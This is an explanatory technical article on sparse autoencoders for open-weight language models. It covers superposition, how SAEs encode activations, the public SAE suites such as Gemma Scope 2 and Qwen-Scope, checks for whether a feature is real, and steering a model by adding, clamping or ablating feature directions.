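# Using sparse autoencoder features to steer open language models, audit their data and diagnose their training

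## Sparse autoencoders and the open models they are trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that translates the internal activity of a larger one into a short list of active features. Researchers mostly use SAEs on large language models, whose internal activity consists of long vectors of numbers that nobody can read directly. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Chinese text or a refusal, though researchers disagree about how far to trust such names. Since 2024, several groups have published SAEs for language models whose weights anyone can download. People outside the large laboratories can use these SAEs to change what a model writes, compare datasets by the features they activate, and examine how a round of training changed the model.

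### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector on its own. Each sublayer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. This vector, updated layer by layer, is called the residual stream. The model uses the final state of the residual stream to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

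Here, an activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each of its residual-stream activations is 4,096 numbers long. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,600 of these activations.

### Superposition

A single coordinate of an activation usually can't be read as standing for one thing, because a coordinate that is large on one subject is also large on several unrelated ones. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In this picture, each feature has a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular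 directions. If the model needs more, some must overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up traces of others.

An example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart, shows why this can work. If only the first feature is present, with strength *t*, measuring the activation along the three directions gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. Setting the negative readings to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three features are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were there. The arrangement works as long as features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues also work out the case of two features that share a single dimension, which stores the difference between them. If each is present 1% of the time, independently, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers about 99% of each feature's variance,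 while the best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

In high dimensions, crowded directions also need not overlap as much as a drawing on paper suggests. A classical bound, which Shi and colleagues restate, gives the smallest possible overlap between the two directions that overlap most. For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is a cosine of about 0.015, which is nearly perpendicular. The directions in a trained model may overlap more than this.

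A coordinate can respond to several features even without superposition. Rotating two perpendicular features, each on its own coordinate, by 45 degrees makes both coordinates respond to both features, but the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. With or without superposition, the goal is to find directions, and an SAE is a method for finding them without anyone specifying in advance what they represent.

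### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define them in the standard way, which with slightly changed letters is

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $n$ numbers, and $z$ is the list of feature values, with $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_j$ of one feature, so the second equation amounts to

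$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j,$$

a weighted sum of the few directions whose features fire, that is, have a value above zero.

To train an SAE, researchers run a large amount of unlabeled text through the language model, keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust the SAE to make the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ small. With no other constraint, the SAE could reconstruct $x$ using thousands of active features at once, which would be no easier to interpret than $x$ itself. Early SAEs therefore added a penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ on the sum of the feature values, which reduces the size of the values as well as the number of active features. Two newer rules better separate the choice of which features are active from the estimate of how strongly they are active.

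The Top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and zeroes the rest. In the version that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write out, negative entries go to zero first, so at most $k$ features fire on any token. The loss then needs no sparsity penalty. The JumpReLU rule gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_j$: a value above the threshold passes unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero. The loss for JumpReLU is

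$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$, or L0, is simply the number of features that fire. A count moves in jumps and so has no useful slope for training to follow, and developers substitute an approximate one. McDougall and colleagues also replace the plain penalty with a quadratic one that pulls the count towards a chosen target.

The width of an SAE is the number of features $M$ in its dictionary, and the expansion factor is $M/n$.

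As a toy example, suppose that activations have two numbers and that an SAE has four features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Its width is 4 and its expansion factor is 2. The encoder measures the activation along each direction, and all offsets are zero. For $x = (3.2,\ 3.9)$, the readings are 3.2, 3.9, 5.04 and −3.2. Top-k with $k = 1$ keeps only the largest, from the third feature, and the decoder returns $5.04 \times (0.6, 0.8) \approx (3.02,\ 4.03)$. The squared error is about 0.05, while the squared length of $x$ is about 25, so "feature 3, at strength 5.04" describes this activation well.

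With $k = 2$, the second feature also survives, and the rebuilt vector becomes $(3.02,\ 7.93)$, which is far from the original. The second and third directions overlap, so an encoder that only measures the vector along each direction counts the shared part twice. The encoder therefore has its own weights. McDougall and colleagues initialize them as the transpose of the decoder's weights, then let the two diverge during training.

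The two sparsity rules treat weak inputs differently. For $x = (0.5,\ 0.2)$ the readings are 0.5, 0.2, 0.46 and −0.5, and Top-k with $k = 1$ still keeps the first feature. JumpReLU with every threshold at 4.5 matches Top-k on the earlier vector but keeps no features on this one. A Top-k SAE thus uses about the same number of features on every token, however weak the readings, while the number varies for a JumpReLU SAE, so the L0 that developers quote for it is an average.

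### Why the weights have to be open

Open weights let people read a model's activations, alter them and retrain the model. A company that sells access to a closed model normally returns only text, but an SAE needs activations as input. Comparing or classifying datasets with features requires reading activations while the model processes the data. Steering requires writing to them as well, because it changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs, without changing the weights. Using a feature to correct a fault in training requires the ability to retrain the model.

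Retraining here means supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). A base model has only learned to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Developers typically use SFT, and often RL, to turn it into an instruct model, which answers questions and follows requests. SFT trains the model on example prompts paired with the responses its developers want, which makes similar responses more likely. In RL, the model generates outputs, called rollouts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

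The SAEs need to be public too, because each one fits a single layer of a single model and making a full set takes substantial resources. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announcement reports that the suite required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters, which few university groups could do.

### The public suites

Google DeepMind (2024) released the original Gemma Scope in July 2024, with hundreds of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, followed the same year for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the models they were trained on are old. Three later suites matter more: Gemma Scope 2, the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and Qwen3-Instruct SAE, described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues,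 2026). In the table, K stands for 1,024 features.

| Suite | Date | Models | Where in the model | Widths | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | All layers and sublayers of 2B and 9B | 16K and up | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | All layers and sublayers | 32K, 128K | L0 of 29 to 35 in Delisle and Tan's tests |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and instruct | All layers; residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16K and 256K; up to 1M on four layers per model | JumpReLU, target L0 from 10 to 150 |
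| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All layers, residual stream only | 32K to 128K | Top-k, 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, instruct | All layers and three sites for 1.7B and 4B; nine residual-stream layers for 8B | 16K and 65K for 1.7B | JumpReLU, target L0 of 80 or 160 for 1.7B |

Gemma Scope 2 is the broadest of these. Besides SAEs, it includes transcoders, which approximate the computation of an MLP sublayer rather than reconstructing an activation as an SAE does. For the instruct models, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base model's SAEs on replies that the Gemma models had generated to real users' prompts.

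He and colleagues, who also work at Alibaba, present their suite as a complement to Qwen-Scope because it covers instruct models, while Qwen-Scope mostly covers base models. They trained it on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, which makes the suite easier to reproduce. The drawback is that this data consists of web pages rather than the conversations instruct models are meant for. In their June paper, they promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

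Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, listed several smaller releases in October 2026, including SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The interpretability company Goodfire has released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model than any covered by the suites in the table (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). No large laboratory seems to have published a new suite since September 2026. The October and November posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, are about other tools, including a catalogue of 8.6 million individual neurons. The new suites that have appeared are by individuals. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, online by September 10, covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model with Top-k SAEs 40,960 features wide, but its maker trained them only on code.

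### How the Qwen team trained Qwen-Scope

Qwen-Scope consists of 14 groups of SAEs, two for each of seven models, called backbones. Five backbones are dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. The other two, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks. Each group has one SAE per layer, for a total of 544 SAEs.

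For the dense backbones, the expansion factor is always 16, which gives widths of 32K, 64K or 80K depending on the size of the residual stream. The two groups differ only in whether $k$ is 50 or 100. For the mixture-of-experts backbones, the team paired a width of 32K with $k = 50$ and a width of 128K, an expansion factor of 64, with $k = 100$. The wider dictionaries are meant to capture finer distinctions, but because width and $k$ change together, a difference between the two groups on these models cannot be attributed to width alone.

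The training text came from Alibaba's in-house pretraining data, which is not public. The Qwen team made two adjustments to keep training stable. One deals with dead features, which are dictionary entries that never fire. Under Top-k, a feature outside the largest $k$ contributes nothing to the rebuilt vector, so the main loss doesn't update it and it can stay dead permanently. The team added an auxiliary loss, with a weight of 1/32, to revive these features, and reports that almost all the released SAEs ended with a negligible number of dead features.

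The team's other adjustment was to discard activations with extremely large norms. A few tokens, very often the first in a sequence, produce activations many times larger than the rest, and these would dominate a squared-error loss. The team found the most outliers in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. It did not publish its cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on SAEs from three layers of Qwen3-8B. At the early and middle layers, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations. These were probably just the first token of each test passage, since the passages were 128 tokens long and one token in 128 is about 0.8%.

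The filter matters to anyone who uses the SAEs, because with every token included, the SAEs at layer 7 did slightly worse than always guessing the average activation. With the extreme tokens removed, the SAEs at the three layers still left 21 to 33% of the variance unexplained, so a list of their features leaves out whatever accounts for that share. Qwen-Scope's figures are similar to those Delisle and Tan give for Gemma Scope (12 to 29%) and Llama Scope (32 to 42%), although the suites differ too much in width and L0 to be ranked.

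Only the SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B were trained on an instruct model. The other six sets were trained on base models, though most people use the instruct versions, and SAEs trained on a base model may not work on its instruct version. The model card *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* reports that base-model SAEs for a Gemma 4 model were useless on its instruct version until retrained.

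## How a feature is found, labelled and tested

Training an SAE produces a numbered list of unlabelled directions. Each Qwen-Scope SAE for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000, and researchers have to work out which ones concern, say, toxic language. A researcher who reports a "toxicity feature" may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the feature fires on toxic text. Counting how often it fires on toxic texts and on harmless ones is enough to support this, provided those texts were not used to choose the feature.

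A stronger claim is that the feature means toxicity. A feature that responds to the word "idiot" fires on many toxic comments, but it also fires on a review of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* and does not fire on a politely worded insult. To establish what a feature means, researchers have to look for texts where it fires without the property being present, or where the property is present and it does not fire.

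The strongest claim about a feature is that the model uses it. Researchers have to intervene to establish this, rather than just read activations, because a model may carry information that has no effect on what it writes. They can set the feature to zero where it normally fires to test whether the model depends on it. They can also add the feature's direction where it is absent, but this only tests whether the direction can change the output.

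### Finding candidates by contrast

The contrastive method starts from a property and two sets of texts, one with the property and one without. The researcher runs both sets through the model and the SAE, then ranks the features by how differently they respond. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team describes one version for steering, which compares each feature's average activation on the two sets. To classify toxic text, the team counts firings instead. A feature fires on a text if its value is above zero on any token, and its score is

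$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean}).$$

A third score, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference in average activation by the typical spread of the values within each set.

To show that the choice of score matters, the table compares three invented features on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, the same number of each that the Qwen team used per language. For simplicity, each feature has the same value every time it fires.

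| Feature | Fires on toxic | Fires on clean | Value when firing | Frequency difference | Mean difference | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 (70%) | 100 (5%) | 2 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| B | 1,900 (95%) | 1,500 (75%) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 40 (2%) | 0 | 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

C ranks first by mean difference, although it misses 98% of the toxic texts. It might detect only one rare slur. A ranks first by the other two scores. B fires on more toxic texts than A, but it also fires on most clean ones.

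All of these scores pick up any difference between the two sets, not just the one the researcher had in mind. Differences in length are easy to overlook. A longer text gives every feature more chances to fire, so if the toxic texts are longer, features unrelated to toxicity get positive scores. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, avoided this by cutting their texts into 64-token pieces. Topic and style are harder to equalize than length. People who want to steer a model can also choose features by their effect on its output.

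### Writing and scoring a label

Automatic interpretation starts from the feature. A language model reads the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and writes a short description of what they share. Nobody has to name a property in advance, so the method can label a whole dictionary. (Labels can also come from datasets whose texts already carry tags.)

A second model usually scores the description. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 texts. A separate copy was then given the description and 100 new texts, 50 that made the feature fire at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not. It predicted which texts made the feature fire. The score is its accuracy, so random guessing gives 0.5.

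This test is easier than it looks, because the 50 texts on which the feature does not fire are chosen at random. Suppose a feature fires only on the word "plaintiff" and its label is "legal proceedings". The label will score close to 1, since random web text is rarely about the law. For the same reason, the test will rarely include a legal text without the word "plaintiff", which would show that the label is too broad. A high score is therefore evidence that the texts on which the feature fires are about legal proceedings, but not that the feature represents legal proceedings in general.

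### Whether another training run finds the same feature

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the features existed in the model independently of the SAE, training with different seeds should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained with different random seeds mostly learn different features. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. SAEs with 32K features on Pythia-160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131K features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs with different seeds on the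 small model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

Wider dictionaries and larger values of *k* reduced the overlap between seeds, and Top-k SAEs agreed less than SAEs with the older L1 penalty. Qwen-Scope's wide Top-k SAEs are therefore probably seed-dependent as well. Longer training increased the overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that more data also helped. It compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, and the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same features.

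A readable label doesn't guarantee that another SAE will learn the same feature. One of Paulo and Belrose's features fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE pointed in a nearly perpendicular direction.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) best address this worry in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 Top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in another run. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing stable features hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features fire less often. The unstable features were also more superficial, with 39% of their labels mentioning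 a substring, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span much the same region of activation space. Each run seems to divide that region into different directions, so a single unstable feature depends partly on the random seed, even though the region itself is a real property of the model.

### Very large activations

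In some models, the most important features are less likely than randomly chosen ones to reappear in another run. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, passing the result back to the language model, and recording how much worse the model predicted the next token. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

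The cause is the handful of tokens with extremely large activations. In the middle layers of the tested models, these tokens put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction with one feature, or with dozens of features that each point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel out. Top-k training does not favor either solution, and each seed produces a different set of features. Zeroing one feature in the set breaks the cancellation and makes the model's predictions worse.

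When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top feature, they still got 88 to 100% of the damage. The damage came from how the SAE had divided up one direction, so it doesn't show that the model relies on a concept. This weakens the common argument that a model must use a feature if removing it causes damage.

The same direction inflates reconstruction scores. Suppose it holds 99% of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance. The SAE then leaves only 0.3% of the total unexplained, which looks excellent. In general, if the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the error on the rest is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported error. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction.

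For the Qwen-Scope SAEs, the error outside that direction was typically 98.8 times the total error when Delisle and Tan included every token. The ratio fell to about 1.03 when they dropped the extreme tokens, as the Qwen team did in training, so users can avoid nearly all of this distortion by dropping those tokens too. The ratio for Gemma Scope 2 was 2.1.

Delisle and Tan propose two fixes. The first removes the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The second is more useful for public SAEs because it needs no retraining. It excludes from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This drops at most 4% of the features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur.

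### Random dictionaries and unreliable benchmarks

Korznikov and colleagues examined whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The constrained SAEs scored close to the normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying texts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing feature values.

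These figures are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because the best results for labels and editing came from the milder version, which still leaves a lot of room for learning. Its cosine limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. After that turn, the direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With the decoder fully frozen, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the explained variance of one type of SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

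The classification result is harder to dismiss. With a frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random direction, yet the best single feature still classified texts with an accuracy of about 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among more than 70,000 random directions, some will correlate with almost any property. So finding one feature that separates two sets of texts moderately well is weak evidence that the SAE learned anything about the property.

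Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real models, all the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types found only 7 to 9% of the true features. Top-k, the type in Qwen-Scope, found 43%. Nearly all the features the SAEs found were frequent, so a rare concept is the least likely to have its own feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a larger artificial test with related and nested features in *SynthSAEBench*. No type of SAE recovered the true features perfectly, and the type that recovered them best was poor at reconstruction.

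Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports that reading with an audit of SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Two SAEBench tests zero selected features and measure the effect on classifiers. At some settings, both gave an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. When one of these tests was repeated on the same SAE at a common setting, its scores averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, so small differences between SAEs on this test are mostly noise.

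Label scores were much steadier, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. But Chanin couldn't check them against known true features, because artificial features have no meaning that a label could describe. The most reliable test used a few features at a time to classify texts from 113 datasets, and even it didn't reliably distinguish variants of the same SAE design. An SAE with a good average can still contain a badly labeled feature, so none of these scores is strong evidence about an individual feature.

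### Chance and surface cues

Anyone who searches a large dictionary will find features that match a property by luck. Testing 32,768 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level produces about 1,600 false hits. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. For each feature, the method generates a decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the property. A classifier then trains on the real features and the decoys together. Let $W$ be the size of a feature's weight minus the size of its decoy's weight. If a feature is irrelevant, $W$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. The method picks the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies

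$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -t\}}{\#\{W \ge t\}} \le 0.1,$$

which aims to keep false discoveries to 10% on average.

Enkhbayar tried this on the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled as positive or negative. The method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had an equally large negative $W$, and that about 13 of the 129 may be false.

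A feature can fail because it duplicates another one or because the sample is too small, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations is too strong. The 10% guarantee also requires an accurate model of how the feature values vary. Enkhbayar assumed a bell curve, which is a poor fit for values that are never negative and are often exactly zero. A simpler safeguard is to test the chosen features on new texts, as the Qwen team did with 1,000 texts per language, because features that scored well by chance lose their advantage there.

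New texts don't help if they share a misleading cue with the old ones. Ma and colleagues tested this on "reasoning features", which other researchers had found by contrasting worked-out solutions with ordinary text. These solutions are full of phrases like "wait" and "let me", so a feature might respond to the phrases alone. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, many of them using Gemma Scope 2, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's *d*. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary web text. Between 45 and 90% of the features responded at least slightly. In the combinations from their main experiments, 23 to 66% responded strongly.

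They examined 248 of the features that had not responded. In up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected, then tried to activate it with texts that contained no reasoning and to avoid activating it with paraphrases of real reasoning. None of the 248 passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook.

This test is severe, because a capable model with ten attempts could probably find counterexamples to many labels that are good enough for practical use. The result is strong evidence against calling any of these features "the reasoning feature", but some could still be useful as rough detectors. Ma and colleagues also do not rule out that reasoning is spread over many features.

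Their theory suggests why SAEs might capture cues more readily than reasoning. An L1 penalty in effect subtracts a fixed amount from every feature value and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose a cue has strength 5 along one direction, while the content of the reasoning is spread over 100 directions at a typical strength of 1 each. The content's squared length is four times the cue's. If the penalty subtracts 2, the cue keeps a strength of 3 and nearly all of the content disappears. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for Top-k.

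They also ran a small steering test, which was largely inconclusive. Amplifying the top-ranked feature cut Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's answers in general.

### The case for reading neurons instead

In late 2026, several researchers argued that SAEs solve a problem that models mostly don't have. They proposed reading the neurons instead, the hidden units inside each MLP. A neuron has an activation on every token and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. It therefore has the same form as an SAE feature, but is part of the model itself.

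In October, Cammarata, of Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic, reported related findings in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about a Gospel's author. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

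It is less clear that neurons give a short description of what a model is doing. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons per token in each layer of a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, not counting one subnetwork that is always on, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons, about twenty times as many as the smallest.

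If the neuron argument holds up, using neurons avoids much of the trouble described above. Neurons need no separate training, so there is no reconstruction error and no disagreement between features trained from different seeds. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, though neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

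SAEs would still be useful, because an SAE on the residual stream describes everything the model has accumulated up to that layer, including what attention added, while a neuron describes only what one MLP adds. Choosing neurons also carries some of the same risks as choosing features. A model with billions of parameters has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a search through them will also find some that match by chance or respond to surface cues.

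### Checks before relying on a feature

The number of checks a feature needs depends on the claim made about it. A feature used to filter toxic text needs only the first three below, while a claim about how the model works needs all six. The checks take modest compute. Ma and colleagues needed about three hours on one GPU to find, inject and try to falsify features for each combination they tested.

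- The feature separates new texts, matched for length and topic, and the researcher reports how many features the search covered.
- It does clearly better than the best feature from the same search with shuffled labels or with a random encoder.
- It stays silent when someone inserts its favorite tokens into unrelated text, and it still fires on paraphrases that avoid them.
- A second SAE for the same layer has a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. For Qwen-Scope's dense models, the versions with *k* = 50 and *k* = 100 allow a rough comparison, though a match is weaker evidence if both started from the same seed.
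- Its score and its rank hold up without the extreme tokens, and it doesn't lie partly along the dominant direction.
- Zeroing it changes the behavior in question more than zeroing other features that fire about as often and as strongly.

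## Steering output by adding or removing a feature

A program steers a model with a feature by changing the model's activation at one layer along the feature's direction. The later layers compute with the changed activation, and the effect ends when the program stops making the change.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest intervention, and the one that *Qwen-Scope* describes, is addition:

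$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

Here $h$ is the activation (written $x$ in the SAE equations), $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Steering changes the activation by the same amount at every steered token, whether or not the feature is already active there.

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, first run the activation through the SAE and record the reconstruction error $h - \hat{h}$, the part of the activation that the SAE misses. They then replace the feature's value $z_f$ with $\alpha$, decode the edited list, and add the error back. Only one term of the decoder's weighted sum has changed, so the result is

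$$h' = \hat{h} + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f + (h - \hat{h}) = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f.$$

Clamping is therefore addition with a strength that varies by token. The strength is large where the feature is inactive, small where its value is already near $\alpha$, and negative where its value is above $\alpha$.

Directional ablation removes whatever the activation contains along the direction. If $d$ has length 1, this is

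$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

Clamping a feature to zero is similar to ablation, but it changes nothing on tokens where the feature doesn't fire, while ablation removes even a weak component. The Qwen team also uses "directional ablation" for $h - \lambda d$, which is addition with a negative strength and subtracts the same amount from every token it is applied to.

The toy SAE from earlier shows the differences. Its third feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). With $k = 1$, this feature has the value 5.04 on a token with activation (3.2, 3.9) and is inactive on a token with activation (0.5, 0.2).

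| Intervention | Result for (3.2, 3.9) | Result for (0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 times the direction | (6.20, 7.90) | (3.50, 4.20) |
| Clamp to 10 | (6.18, 7.87) | (6.50, 8.20) |
| Clamp to 0 | (0.18, −0.13) | (0.50, 0.20) |
| Directional ablation | (0.18, −0.13) | (0.22, −0.17) |
| Subtract 5 times the direction | (0.20, −0.10) | (−2.50, −3.80) |

Clamping to 10 adds 4.96 times the direction to the first token's activation and 10 times the direction to the second's. The fixed subtraction in the last row works well on the first token but pushes the second far in the opposite direction, because there was almost nothing to remove.

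Clamping a feature is equivalent to adding a multiple of its decoder direction only if the SAE's reconstruction error is added back to the decoder's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) leaves this error out, so its method changes the model's activation even at strength zero. With the Qwen3-8B SAEs described earlier, this would discard a substantial share of the activation's variance.

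### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

In the Qwen team's demonstration program, *SAE Feature Explorer*, the operator picks a layer and a feature, lists the prompt tokens to steer, and decides whether to steer the generated tokens too. The program then adds the feature's direction at a strength of 5 ("Light"), 20 ("Medium") or 100 ("Strong"), or at a value the operator enters.

If the operator has first used the program to compare two texts, the program rescales these presets by the difference in how often the feature fires on each text. That difference is at most 1, so "Strong" then means at most 10 instead of 100. The presets are only a starting point, because how often a feature fires doesn't measure how large its activations are.

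The right strength depends on the size of the activation. Suppose an activation has length 100 and a perpendicular feature direction has length 1. Adding 5 times the direction turns the activation by about 3 degrees, 100 times turns it by 45 degrees, and 500 times turns it by 79 degrees. The model rescales activations before each sublayer, so at high strengths little of the original content reaches the sublayer. Activations also tend to grow with depth, so the same strength has a larger effect in an early layer. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) found in *Control Reinforcement Learning* that large strengths in early layers made a model's answers worse.

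Features in the same layer can also need different steering strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore tuned each feature separately on Gemma 2 9B. They tested 20 values between 100 and 575, clamping the feature to one value at a time on every token and generating 20 responses at each value, for a total of 400 responses per feature.

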